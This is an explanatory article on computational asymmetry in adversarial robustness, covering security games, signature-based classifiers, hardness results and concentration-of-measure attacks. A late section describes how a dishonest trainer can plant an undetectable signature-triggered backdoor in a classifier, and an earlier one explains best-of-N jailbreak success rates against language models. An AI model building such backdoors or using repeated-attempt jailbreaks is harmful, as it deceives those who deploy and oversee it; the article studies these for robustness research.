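# Computational asymmetry between attackers and defenders in adversarial robustness

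## What does it mean for robustness to depend on the attacker's computing power?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker chooses to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Often it is a natural input with a slight change, such as a photograph that any person would still recognise after a few pixels are altered. It can also be physical. According to SecurityWeek, the US standards agency NIST gives the example of confusing lane markings that a self-driving car has to read.

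An attacker needs computation to search for adversarial examples. A model can therefore be safe either because almost none exist or because many exist but no attacker has enough computing power to find them. Research on provable robustness has mostly aimed for the absence of adversarial examples. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2020) asked whether machine learning could instead rely on the computational difficulty of the search, as cryptography does.

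### Existing and being findable

Encryption is the model for security that depends on the attacker's computing power. If someone encrypts a long file with a 128-bit key, an eavesdropper with unlimited computation could find the key by trying all 2¹²⁸ possibilities until one produced readable text. Garg and colleagues note that no method that encrypts a long message with a much shorter key is secure against unlimited computation. The file is still safe in practice, because 2¹²⁸ is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and a machine testing a trillion keys a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all.

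An attack can be fully known and still be useless because it requires too much computation. On 30 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a method that a future quantum computer could use to attack two encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that a panel of cryptographers estimated the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. The panel called the attack "galactic", the field's word for an algorithm that has a theoretical advantage but needs more computation than anyone could perform.

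If a system is safe only because an attack takes too much computation, it stops being safe when somebody finds a faster attack. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model found a hidden symmetry in the mathematics of HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. For the smallest test version, this cut the work of recovering a secret key from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that AI had not publicly broken any widely used encryption by 28 November 2026. Within a week, though, the US National Security Agency was urging an immediate move to stronger standards after AI companies privately disclosed unknown weaknesses, according to a Wall Street Journal report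 quoted in *AI’s Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption’s Door* (Parekh, 2026).

### The basic vocabulary

The perturbation budget, written b, is the largest change the attacker may make to an input. For strings of bits, the usual measure of change is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings differ. The strings 10110 and 10011 are at distance 2, so an attacker needs b to be at least 2 to turn one into the other.

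An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps. Trying every n-bit key takes 2ⁿ steps, which eventually outgrows every fixed power of n. At n = 128, n³ is about 2 million, while 2ⁿ is about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

Circuit size measures computing power by the number of elementary logic operations (AND, OR, NOT) in a computation. For example, checking whether two n-bit strings are equal takes a few operations per bit, so a circuit of size proportional to n is enough. This measure gives the attacker and the defender each a number, which is convenient when their resources differ. A bounded attacker has a stated limit, usually polynomial time or a given circuit size, while an unbounded attacker has no limit and finds an adversarial example whenever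 one exists.

Cryptographers require an attacker's chance of success to be negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than the inverse of every polynomial as the security parameter n grows. (The security parameter is a quantity, such as key length, that the defender increases to make attacks harder.) They don't require the chance to be zero, because anyone can guess a key by luck. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but n⁻¹⁰ is not. The definition applies only to large n. At n = 20, 2⁻ⁿ is about one in a million, while n⁻¹⁰ is about one in ten trillion, and the order reverses only near n = 59.

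NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, however long it takes to find one. Basu and Sabin use the example of Sudoku, where filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a completed grid takes seconds. The P versus NP question, still open in late November 2026, is whether every problem in NP can also be solved in polynomial time.

Adversarial examples may be hard to find, but a candidate is easy to check by counting the changed bits and running the model once. If P equalled NP, an attacker with the model's description and the correct label could find an adversarial example within budget in polynomial time whenever one existed, so in theory the difference between bounded and unbounded attackers would disappear. Garg and colleagues went further, proving that if bounded attackers do noticeably worse than unbounded ones on a task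 whose data an efficient program can generate, then NP contains problems that are hard on average. This is a stronger kind of hardness than having a few hard instances.

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert. More precisely, f is one-way if it is easy to compute and every polynomial-time algorithm, given y = f(x) for a random n-bit input x, has only a negligible chance of returning an input that f maps to y. Multiplication of two large primes is the familiar candidate. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) published the two 135-digit prime factors of a 270-digit challenge number, which Weis found using Anthropic's model Claude. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (one GPU-year is one graphics processor running for a year). Multiplying the factors back together takes a computer a tiny fraction of a second.

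Longer RSA keys are harder to break. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2048 bits or more remained secure. Nobody has proved that any one-way function exists. A proof would show that P and NP differ, so cryptographers assume that such functions exist and build on that assumption.

### The security game

Cryptographers define security through a game between a challenger, who runs the system, and an attacker. Garg and colleagues defined such a game for robustness. The game starts from a classification task (a distribution of labelled inputs), a learning algorithm and a perturbation budget b.

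1. The challenger draws a set of labelled examples from the distribution and trains a model h on them.
2. The challenger draws a fresh test example, an input x with its correct label y, and hands both to the attacker.
3. The attacker gets query access to the model, which means submitting inputs and seeing the outputs, and may draw more examples from the distribution. The attacker then returns an input x′.

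If the attacker returns x unchanged, it wins when h(x) ≠ y, meaning the model gets the original input wrong. If x′ differs from x, the attacker wins only when x′ is within Hamming distance b of x, h(x′) ≠ y, and the model does not flag x′. A flag is a special output that a model may give instead of a label to mark an input as tampered with.

Suppose the inputs are black-and-white drawings of digits with 784 pixels each, b is 10, and the challenger draws a 7. An attacker who flips six pixels and gets the answer 1 wins, unless the change triggers the flag. Flipping twelve pixels loses the game, regardless of the model's answer.

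Garg and colleagues have a separate rule for unchanged inputs because the model can flag inputs. A model that flags an unchanged input has failed its user, and they count that as an error. If they had applied the conditions for changed inputs to all inputs, a model could have scored a lower risk under attack than with no attacker.

In their version of the game, Garg and colleagues compare the model's answer with the label of the original x, whereas some researchers compare it with the true label of x′. The two versions agree for natural images and speech, where small changes don't alter the right answer, but they can differ on tasks where small changes do. The game also extends to attackers who can read the model's internal parameters and so have more information than those who can only send queries.

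### Three kinds of risk, two kinds of robustness

The game yields three probabilities for a model h.

- Ordinary risk, Risk(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y], is the error rate when nobody attacks. It is also the winning rate of a lazy attacker who always hands back x.
- Risk under unbounded attack, AdvRisk_b(h), is the highest winning probability that any attacker with perturbation budget b can reach, at any cost in computation.
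- Risk under attack by circuits of size s, AdvRisk_b,s(h), is the highest winning probability among attackers with the same perturbation budget whose circuits have size s. The circuits may query the model.

More computation never hurts the attacker, so Risk(h) ≤ AdvRisk_b,s(h) ≤ AdvRisk_b(h). If these values are 2%, 3% and 60%, then more than half of all test inputs have an adversarial example within budget, but an attacker of size s can win at most 3% of games, one percentage point more than with no attack.

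Information-theoretic robustness means that AdvRisk_b(h) itself is small, so adversarial examples have to be absent or rare. Computational robustness asks for less. A learning algorithm is computationally robust with risk at most R if, for every polynomial s(n), there is a negligible function negl(n) such that

AdvRisk_b,s(n) ≤ R(n) + negl(n),

where the risk is that of the models it produces on inputs governed by n. Adversarial examples may be everywhere, as long as polynomial-size attackers almost never profit from them.

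Like the definition of negligible, this describes what happens as n grows. A deployed model has a fixed size, and for that case Garg and colleagues allow a concrete version, which sets a number s and requires that no circuit of size s win with probability above R. A company releasing a model would presumably want this version, but it is harder to derive from a theorem stated only in terms of polynomials.

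Every risk here refers to the best attacker in its class, so an experiment with one attack gives only a lower bound on the risk. If the attack fails, the model may be robust, or there may be a better attack that nobody has tried. It is easier to refute a claim of robustness. If training and sampling run in polynomial time, an attacker can do so by playing the game repeatedly against an honest challenger and winning noticeably more often than R allows.

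### What "asymmetry" can mean

"Computational asymmetry between attack and defence" can refer to any of three comparisons, and a result about one may have no bearing on the others.

To compare bounded with unbounded attackers, we hold the model fixed and study the gap between AdvRisk_b,s and AdvRisk_b, which is the risk that unlimited computation would add. Garg and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, this gap can be large on a task they built with digital signatures. On other tasks it mostly disappears. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, considered inputs with independent coordinates, like a string of n coin flips, and models with some constant initial error rate. They showed that a polynomial-time attack can find adversarial examples by changing on the order of √n coordinates. For n = 10,000,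 √n is 100, or one coordinate in a hundred, though the theorem leaves a constant factor open. Garg and colleagues left open whether any natural task, such as image classification, has a useful gap.

The defender's computing power matters too, because a robust model might exist but take too much computation to learn. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2019) constructed tasks where a simple linear rule is easy to learn and classifies ordinary inputs well, and a robust classifier exists, but no efficient algorithm can learn a robust one. Their construction assumes that factoring large numbers is hard, as Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) explain in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*. This hardness works against the defender rather than the attacker, the reverse of the signature construction.

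The two effects can occur together. Garg and colleagues combined their signatures with a hard-to-learn task. On the resulting task, unbounded attackers almost always defeat the model that any polynomial-time learner produces, but there is a classifier that withstands bounded attackers.

In another case, both sides have limited computing power but one has more, as when a government laboratory attacks a small company's model. Neither side need face an intractable problem. The useful theorems for this comparison give attacker and defender explicit circuit sizes and state how many times larger one must be to guarantee a win. Measurements can also help if they record how much computation the attacker used. A proof that polynomial-time attackers fail in the limit helps little, because it need not show what difference a thousandfold advantage makes for models of the size people run.

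### Jailbreaks and the number of attempts

Language models fit the game loosely. Developers train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with making a weapon, and a jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with such a request anyway. Compliance counts as the wrong answer here. A limit on flipped bits makes little sense, since the attacker may reword the request, misspell it or put it inside a story, as long as the harmful content survives.

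The attacker's effort can be measured in attempts, each of which requires at least one run of the model. The attack success rate at N attempts (ASR@N) is the share of harmful requests in a test set that succeed at least once in N tries. If the test set has 200 requests and 30 of them get through at least once in 100 tries, ASR@100 is 15%. In a best-of-N attack, which tries N random variants of a request, the success rate rises predictably with N.

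Even a low success rate per try can let an attacker through after enough tries. If each try had an independent 1% chance of working, at least one of 100 tries would succeed about 63% of the time, whereas 100 random guesses at a 128-bit key would give an eavesdropper almost no chance of finding it. ASR@N also measures only one attack procedure, while AdvRisk_b,s covers every attacker of a given size, so a low ASR@N may come from a robust model or from a weak attack.

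## How can digital signatures make a classifier safe only against bounded attackers?

Garg and colleagues built a new task around an ordinary classifier that small changes to its input can fool. Adversarial examples still exist on the new task, but finding one requires forging a digital signature, which no polynomial-time attacker can do if standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

### What a signature guarantees

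A digital signature lets anyone check that a message came from the holder of a secret key and that nobody has altered it since. A signature scheme consists of three efficient algorithms:

- Key generation produces a secret signing key sk and a public verification key vk.
- Signing takes sk and a message m and produces a string σ, the signature of m.
- Verification takes vk, m and σ and either accepts or rejects.

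Verification must accept every honestly made signature. The scheme must also be unforgeable, meaning that a polynomial-size attacker who knows vk and receives a signature on one message of its choice has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on a different message. Signature schemes for everyday use must stay unforgeable after an attacker has seen many signed messages, but this construction only requires it after one.

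The security of a signature scheme that Leslie Lamport invented in the 1970s depends on the difficulty of inverting a one-way function f. To sign a single bit, the signer picks two random strings r₀ and r₁, keeps them secret, and publishes f(r₀) and f(r₁). The signature of 0 is r₀ and the signature of 1 is r₁. Anyone can verify a signature by applying f to it and comparing the result with the published value. A forger who has seen r₀ and wants to sign 1 must find a string that f maps to f(r₁), which means inverting f. A forger with unlimited computation could do this by trying every string. Cryptographers can build signature schemes for messages of any length from any one-way function.

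*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) explains that valid message-signature pairs form a sparse set. Anyone with the public key can recognise a valid pair, but producing one requires the secret key.

### A first attempt

Let Q be a classification task whose inputs are strings of d bits, and let h be a classifier for it with ordinary risk α. Suppose an unbounded attacker who may flip b bits makes h misclassify with probability β, much larger than α. In the new task, each input x comes with a signature σ of x, always made with the same secret key, and the label stays the same. The new classifier returns h(x) if σ is valid and otherwise flags the input as tampered with.

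Finding another valid signature for the same x doesn't help an attacker, because the classifier still outputs h(x). To change the output, the attacker has to change x into some x′ that fools h and supply a valid signature for x′. The signature is short, so overwriting it uses little of the perturbation budget, but forging a valid one takes more computation than a bounded attacker can do.

Garg and colleagues found two faults in this version. First, the classifier needs the key vk, but in standard learning theory a learner sees only examples. They point out that if the designer of a task could give the learner extra information, the designer could give it a robust classifier, and the task would be trivial. Second, only the holder of sk can generate examples, but the game needs a distribution that anyone can sample. Publishing sk would let anyone sample it, but would also let anyone forge signatures.

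### A fresh key for every input

They fix this by generating a new key pair for every example and putting the verification key in the input. Anyone can then produce examples, and the classifier reads the key it needs from the input.

An attacker could then change vk to a nearby key vk′ whose signing key they know, and sign anything. To prevent this, the construction stores vk in an error-correcting code, a longer encoding that lets a decoder recover the original even if some bits are flipped. A simple code repeats each bit five times and decodes by majority vote, which corrects any two flips. Better codes correct flips in a constant fraction of all positions, wherever they occur, while lengthening the message by only a constant factor.

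Here [vk] is the encoded key, n is its length in bits, and er is the fraction of its bits that can be flipped without making decoding fail. Sampling an example takes three steps.

1. Draw an input x with its label y from the original task.
2. Generate a fresh pair (sk, vk), compute the signature σ of x, and encode vk as [vk].
3. Output the input (x, σ, [vk]) with the label y, and leave sk out.

The new classifier, hₙ, decodes the key, verifies σ, and returns either h(x) or a flag. It contains no secret, so an attacker can be allowed to read all of it.

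### The theorem and its proof

Let ℓ(n) be the length of the signature. The main theorem of Garg and colleagues has two halves. For every polynomial s(n),

AdvRisk_er·n,s(hₙ) ≤ α + negl(n),

and for unbounded attackers

AdvRisk_b+ℓ(n)(hₙ) ≥ AdvRisk_b(h).

In the first line, polynomial-size attackers who may flip er·n bits barely raise the error rate above its level without an attack. In the second, unbounded attackers do at least as well against hₙ as against the original h, provided they get ℓ(n) extra flips for the signature.

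The proof of the first half starts with an attacker who makes at most er·n flips. The decoder recovers the original vk however those flips alter its encoding. If the classifier doesn't flag the altered input, the signature σ′ must be valid for x′ under that key. Either x′ equals x and the answer is still h(x), which is wrong with probability α, or x′ differs from x and the attacker has forged a signature.

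Suppose some attacker managed this with more than negligible probability. Then one could build a forger: draw an x, ask the signer for its signature, encode vk, pass the whole input to the attacker, and read off x′ and σ′. The forger is only polynomially larger than the attacker, so its success would contradict the unforgeability of the scheme. (The argument assumes that small circuits can run h and sample the original task. Otherwise the signatures must stay secure even against forgers who have access to both.)

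Proving that an unbounded attacker succeeds needs no cryptography. The attacker finds the nearest x′ that h gets wrong, at most b flips away, and tries every string of ℓ(n) bits until one verifies as a signature of x′. Such a string exists because an honest signer could have produced one, and the attacker can find it without recovering the signing key.

The signatures have to be short, or the unbounded attacker would need as many flips to replace one as to attack the key. Garg and colleagues use signatures whose length is a power of log n. Such signatures exist if some one-way functions are exponentially hard to invert, which is a stronger assumption than the existence of one-way functions. Because the signatures are so short, the "unbounded" attacker doesn't need unlimited computation. With signatures of (log₂ n)² bits, trying them all takes n^(log₂ n) steps, which grows faster than every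 polynomial but far more slowly than 2ⁿ.

### An illustrative example

In this example with invented numbers, each original input is a drawing of a digit with 784 black-or-white pixels, and flipping 20 pixels is enough to fool the base classifier h. The signature has 384 bits. The encoded key has 10,000 bits, and the decoder can correct up to 1,000 flipped bits. A complete input is therefore 784 + 384 + 10,000 = 11,168 bits long.

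The unbounded attacker flips 20 pixels and replaces the signature, for a total of at most 404 flips. The total would probably be closer to 212, because a forged signature that looks random matches the old one in about half its positions. A bounded attacker fails with any number of flips up to 1,000, except on drawings that h already gets wrong.

The guarantee does not hold beyond 1,000 flips. An attacker can generate a new key pair and overwrite the encoded key. Two unrelated 10,000-bit encodings differ in about 5,000 places, and the decoder corrects up to 1,000 errors, so this takes roughly 4,000 flips, plus up to 404 for the picture and its signature. Whether a bounded attacker can succeed with an intermediate number of flips, such as 2,000, depends on the code and the keys.

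The budget of 1,000 is larger than the whole picture, so a bounded attacker could replace a drawing of a 7 with a perfect drawing of a 1, and the classifier would still flag it. The same is true of the theorem in general, because d stays fixed while n grows, so the budget er·n eventually exceeds the length of the original input. The classifier is safe only because it checks whether the picture has been changed, and it is no better at recognising digits than before.

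### When the classifier must always answer

Any attacker can still make this classifier refuse to answer, because flipping one pixel invalidates the signature. The attacker loses the security game if the classifier refuses, but in practice a refusal can be a serious failure. Garg and colleagues give the example of a system that reads traffic signs and has to decide in real time.

*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) defines signatures that still verify after small adversarial changes to the message. These signatures wouldn't solve the problem here by themselves, because a scheme that tolerated 20 flipped pixels would also accept an image with the 20 flips that fool h.

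Garg and colleagues instead built a second task, with labels 0 and 1 in equal proportion, on which the classifier never flags anything. Each input contains a string x and a verification key, both encoded with error-correcting codes, followed by n copies of one short string. The short string is a valid signature of x if the label is 1, and a random string that isn't a valid signature if the label is 0. The classifier answers 1 if at least one copy verifies, and 0 otherwise.

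Without an attack, this classifier is always right. An attacker can turn a 1 into a 0 only by spoiling all n copies, which takes at least n flips and exceeds the budget of er·n. To turn a 0 into a 1, the attacker needs a valid signature of x and has never seen one. Bounded attackers therefore succeed with negligible probability. An unbounded attacker can find a valid signature by exhaustive search and write it over one of the copies, which takes at most ℓ(n) flips. The classifier then outputs 1 on every input and is wrong half the time.

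With the earlier illustrative numbers, there would be 10,000 copies of a 384-bit string. A bounded attacker with 1,000 flips could spoil at most 1,000 copies, leaving 9,000 intact, while an unbounded attacker would need at most 384 flips. The drawback is that the construction can no longer be applied to an arbitrary task, because the label depends only on whether the signature is valid.

*Overparameterization from Computational Constraints* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2022) gives a later version, which encodes the label bit and its signature together using a list-decodable code. When an encoding is too damaged to identify a single message, the decoder returns a short list of every message that could have been the original. The classifier then checks the signature on each entry. Against a bounded attacker, only the true label has a valid signature, so the classifier recovers it. An unbounded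 attacker can forge a signature for the opposite label and change half the positions, leaving a string equally far from both encodings.

Coding theory had already used limits on an attacker's computing power in this way. Micali, Peikert and colleagues showed in *Optimal Error Correction Against Computationally Bounded Noise* that if the source of the errors has limited computing power, a code over a large alphabet can recover the message uniquely even when a fraction 1 − √R of the symbols are wrong, where R is the share of the transmission that carries information. The classical limit is (1 − R)/2. At R = 1/4, the tolerable share of errors rises from 37.5% to 50%.

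In the 2022 task, safety against unbounded attackers also requires a larger model. Each input contains a second copy of the label, masked with a bit that depends on a long string s, which is the same for the whole task. A model that has memorised s can remove the mask and read the label even after a forgery. Garg and colleagues proved that any model at most half the length of s, in bits, has an error rate of at least one third under unbounded attack, and the length of s can be any chosen polynomial. By contrast, a model with no parameters and no training data can be safe against bounded attackers.

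### Could another classifier resist everyone?

The main theorem is about one classifier, hₙ. Another classifier for the same task might withstand even unbounded attackers, making the cryptography unnecessary. This possibility is hard to rule out. For images, human judgement is a classifier that small changes don't fool, so a robust classifier exists in principle.

Garg and colleagues therefore asked only about classifiers that a polynomial-time learner can find. On their combination of signatures with a hard-to-learn task, every polynomial-time learner L satisfies

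AdvRisk_b+ℓ(n)(L) ≥ 1 − negl(n),

while the signature-checking classifier has risk at most α against bounded attackers who may flip a constant fraction of the key's bits. The result says only that this classifier exists. But if the base task has an ordinary classifier that is easy to learn, a learner can find that one and add the verification step, which needs no training.

### Why a hardness assumption is unavoidable

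This approach relies on unproved assumptions about one-way functions. Garg and colleagues showed that some such assumption is necessary, because any gap between what bounded and unbounded attackers can achieve can be used to generate computationally hard puzzles.

The puzzles are Boolean formulas, expressions built from true-or-false variables with AND, OR and NOT. A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of values makes it true. Each puzzle starts with the first two steps of the security game, which produce a trained model h and a test input x with label y. A standard method, the Cook–Levin reduction, then converts the short program that checks a proposed x′ into a formula that is true exactly when the program accepts. Finding values that make the formula true therefore means finding an adversarial example.

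Let β now be the model's risk under unbounded attack and α its risk under bounded attack. A random puzzle has a solution with probability at least β, but efficient algorithms solve it with probability at most about α. To widen the gap between these probabilities, the proof combines n/(β − α)² puzzles and requires solutions to a fraction (α + β)/2 of them.

With α = 3%, β = 60% and n = 100, a bundle holds 308 puzzles. About 185 of them have solutions and the solver has to solve 97, so almost every bundle is solvable. An efficient algorithm solves about 9 puzzles per bundle on average, so it can solve 97 in at most one bundle in ten, or its average would be higher. Finally, requiring solutions to many independent bundles at once makes the algorithm's chance of success negligible. The result is an efficient program that prints formulas that are almost certainly satisfiable but that no efficient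 algorithm can solve.

The argument requires that the gap be at least the inverse of some polynomial, and that an efficient program can sample the data, train the model and measure the size of a change. Most machine learning plausibly meets the efficiency conditions, so an unconditional proof that a family of image classifiers has a useful gap of this kind would also settle P versus NP.

Garg and colleagues left open whether a robustness gap also implies one-way functions, which signatures need. A one-way function f lets someone create a puzzle with a known answer by choosing x and publishing f(x). The formulas above almost certainly have solutions, but the program that prints them need not have computed any. Degwekar and colleagues did derive one-way functions from a different gap, which arises when robust classifiers exist but are hard to learn.

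### The inputs come already signed

One objection is that the task is artificial. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) summarises the idea as requiring attackers to provide a valid signature for their inputs, but a classifier for natural images can't require this because photographs don't carry signatures.

Signing real inputs only helps if a trustworthy party signs them before an attacker can tamper with them. A camera could sign each photograph as it takes it, which would expose later changes to the file but not a sticker on the road, because the camera would sign the picture of the sticker too. The construction is weaker still against an attacker who writes the whole input, because they can generate a key pair, sign an input that h misclassifies, and pass verification. The perturbation budget excludes this attack by assuming that every input starts out honest, but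 a jailbreak prompt has no honest original unless a trusted party signs the language model's instructions in advance.

Where signing is practical, there is less need for the classifier. Sayin, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Reliable Smart Road Signs*, considered road signs that carry machine-readable codes, visible for instance in infrared. A road authority could sign these codes and install one verification key in every car. This is the same as the first attempt, but its two faults matter only in learning theory, because an authority can publish one key and keep the other secret. However, the code could then state what the sign means, and the car would have nothing to classify. Sayin and colleagues also noted that people can't read such codes, so an attacker has no reason to keep the changes small, and the error-correcting code depends on that limit.

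Garg and colleagues anticipated the objection that their result is ad hoc. They replied that their goal was to prove existence, and that there had been no provable evidence before their work that computational hardness could help robust learning. They also argued that the idea may carry over to natural tasks, because there are exponentially many ways to tamper with a long input.

The first part of this reply is right. The second is weaker, since a large search space doesn't make a search hard. Efficient attacks succeed on strings of coin flips, even though there are exponentially many ways to change them. Forging a signature is hard because an almost correct signature looks no better than a random one, so the forger can't tell whether the search is getting closer. An image classifier usually gives the attacker that information, because its confidence in the right answer falls gradually as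 the picture changes. Most attacks use this gradual fall to guide their search. A natural task would need something that hides it, and nobody has identified anything in photographs that does.

### Attempts on natural images

Some researchers tried to apply cryptography to image classifiers by giving them a secret key. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposed a secret transformation inside the classifier. The attacker may know the architecture and training data and observe the outputs, but has no access to the secret part. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) proposed scrambling each image with a key just before it enters the model. The key can be changed by retraining the model.

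According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a defence can legitimately rely on a secret, but the secret must be easy to replace and an attacker must not be able to extract it by querying the system. These image defences, however, lack the proof that the signature construction relies on, which shows that any successful attacker could be turned into a forger. Their support was experimental and did not hold up. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) reports that attacks designed with the defence in mind can get past the previous key-based defence, and proposes a new one.

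One known construction creates a provable gap on natural inputs, but it doesn't help a defender. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* describes how a dishonest trainer can add a signature check to any classifier. The check treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. Ordinary inputs fail the check and get the usual answer, while an input with a valid signature gets whatever answer the trainer chose. The trainer holds the signing key, so they can control the result for any input by changing it slightly. Nobody else can efficiently find an input that passes the check, even with full access to the model.

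If the original classifier had no adversarial examples, the altered one has them everywhere, and only the trainer or an unbounded attacker can find them. This meets the definition of a gap between bounded and unbounded attackers without requiring signed photographs. But the alteration creates the gap by making the model more vulnerable to unbounded attackers, without making it any safer against bounded ones.

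The tasks known to have a gap that would help a defender are still artificial. Garg and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it was an open question whether such effects occur in real-world problems. More recent theory has moved from classification to generative tasks, where an input can have many valid answers. But in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) again designed their own tasks, building one of them from unforgeable tokens hidden by encryption.

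## When does limiting the attacker's computing power not help?

On some tasks, limiting the attacker's computing power barely helps the defender. One example is product distributions, where the input's n coordinates are independent. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody give a polynomial-time attack for these that changes only about √n coordinates and works on every classifier with a constant error rate, regardless of how it was trained.

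### Why the adversarial examples exist

The examples exist because of concentration of measure: in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to every set that isn't too small.

Limiting the attacker's computing power doesn't help when the attacker can change the classifier's answer without searching. One example is the majority function on 10,000 fair coin flips, which answers 1 if more than half of the bits are ones. The number of ones averages 5,000, with a standard deviation of √10,000/2 = 50. If an input has 5,050 ones, turning any 51 of them into zeros reverses the answer. Changing about 50 bits, or 0.5% of the input, is typically enough, and changing 100 is enough for about 95% of inputs. With a million bits, the standard deviation is 500, which is only 0.05% of the input.

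Changing an input can reverse the classifier's answer without making it wrong. If the true label is also the majority, the classifier is right about the changed input. Garg and colleagues still count this as a win for the attacker, because their security game uses the label of the original input. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody more strictly require the answer to be wrong for the changed input, so their theorem applies only to classifiers that already make some errors.

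Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, calculated how many bit flips are enough to cause errors when inputs are uniformly random bit strings and the classifier errs on 1% of them. For 10,000-bit strings, about 117 flips are enough to turn half of all inputs into errors, and about 234 are enough for 99%. This holds for any classifier with that error rate, because the errors are hardest to reach when they form a ball, such as all strings with at least 5,117 ones. A typical string has about 5,000 ones, so it is about 117 flips from that ball.

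Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument to all product distributions and many other spaces. Suppose errors make up 1% of inputs, and more than 99% of inputs lie within distance b of any set containing at least half of them. If at least half of all inputs were further than b from every error, then more than 99% of inputs would lie within b of that set, and some of those would have to be errors, which is a contradiction. So more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error. Applying concentration again to these inputs shows that more than 99% of inputs lie within 2b of an error.

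### From existence to an efficient search

An attacker who knows all this still doesn't know which coordinates to change. Suppose a classifier errs whenever the input matches a secret 10,000-bit pattern in more than half of its positions. If an input matches in 4,950 positions, flipping 51 of the mismatched bits causes an error. Flipping 100 random bits has less than one chance in a million of causing one, because the flips that add matches and the flips that remove them mostly cancel out.

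*Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) uses secret patterns like this to prove that two simple kinds of search fail in general. In the first, the attacker chooses a polynomial number of nearby test inputs in advance. In the second, the attacker tests only inputs within the perturbation budget. Every test before the first success returns "no error", so the second attacker might as well have chosen all the tests in advance too. An efficient attacker has to test the classifier on inputs much further from the original input than the one they finally submit.

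The attack of Mahloujifar and Mahmoody does this. It goes through the coordinates in order and keeps track of p, the chance of an error if the coordinates so far stay as they are and all the later ones are drawn afresh. The attacker estimates p by generating many random endings and counting the errors. At each coordinate, the attacker applies a threshold τ:

1. If some value would raise p by at least τ, use that value.
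2. Otherwise, if the present value would lower p by at least τ, replace it with the best value found.
3. Otherwise, leave the coordinate alone.

With the secret pattern, p starts at about 50%. It rises to 50.4% if the first bit matches the pattern and falls to 49.6% if it doesn't. Sampling about 250,000 random endings for each value of the bit is enough to detect the difference, which reveals one bit of the pattern. An attacker who does this for each of the first 200 bits has to change about 100 of them, and then wins about 98% of the time.

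The proof for an arbitrary classifier relies on p ending at either 0 or 1, since the whole input is fixed by then. Each coordinate the attacker leaves alone moves p by less than τ, with no downward drift on average, so the combined effect over n coordinates is only about τ√n. If τ is somewhat smaller than μ/√n, where μ is the initial error rate, these movements are very unlikely to take p from μ to 0, so p ends at 1. Each change the attacker makes raises p by about τ on average, and p can't exceed 1, so the attacker makes at most about 1/τ changes, which is on the order of √n/μ.

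The same proof works for any property that the attacker can check. A classifier that flags suspicious inputs is no safer if it makes unflagged errors at a constant rate, because the attacker can target those errors.

### The link to coin tossing

The attack grew out of research on collective coin tossing, in which n parties who distrust each other broadcast messages and a fixed rule turns them into a shared random bit. In the attack on a classifier, the coordinates replace the messages, and the bit indicates whether the classifier errs.

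Ben-Or and Linial showed in the 1980s that a majority vote can withstand about √n corrupted parties out of n, and conjectured that no protocol does better. Haitner and Karidi-Heller (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound on Adaptively Secure Full-Information Coin Flip*, proved the conjecture up to logarithmic factors. An earlier attack by Kalai, Komargodski and Raz applied to protocols in which each party sends one message, but it took exponential time and couldn't always bias the result in a chosen direction.

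Mahloujifar and Mahmoody avoided both problems by letting the attacker see each message before deciding whether to replace it. Goldwasser, Kalai and Park had introduced this stronger attacker in *Adaptively Secure Coin-Flipping, Revisited* (2015). In an example from Haitner and Karidi-Heller, each party sends 0 with probability 1/n and 1 otherwise, and the result is 1 only if every message is 1. An attacker who must corrupt parties before seeing their messages can control half of them and still get a 1 only about 61% of the time, because one of the others may send a 0. An attacker who sees the messages first can get a 1 by replacing the zeros, and on average there is only one. Someone who attacks a classifier normally sees the whole input, so the stronger model is the natural one here.

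### The exact bound

To raise the error rate from μ to ρ, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody proved that the attacker needs to change on average at most

b = (2/μ) · √(n · ln(2/(1 − ρ)))

coordinates. The attacker must be able to query the classifier, draw fresh inputs and look up the true label of any input. If the true labels come from human judgement, that last condition is demanding. (The attacker doesn't need true labels if the aim is only to change the classifier's answer.)

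The number of changes is √n, up to logarithmic factors, if the error rate μ is at least 1/(log n)^c for some constant c. If μ is smaller but shrinks more slowly than log n/√n, the changes are still a vanishing share of the input. For even smaller μ, the bound is not useful, although adversarial examples still exist.

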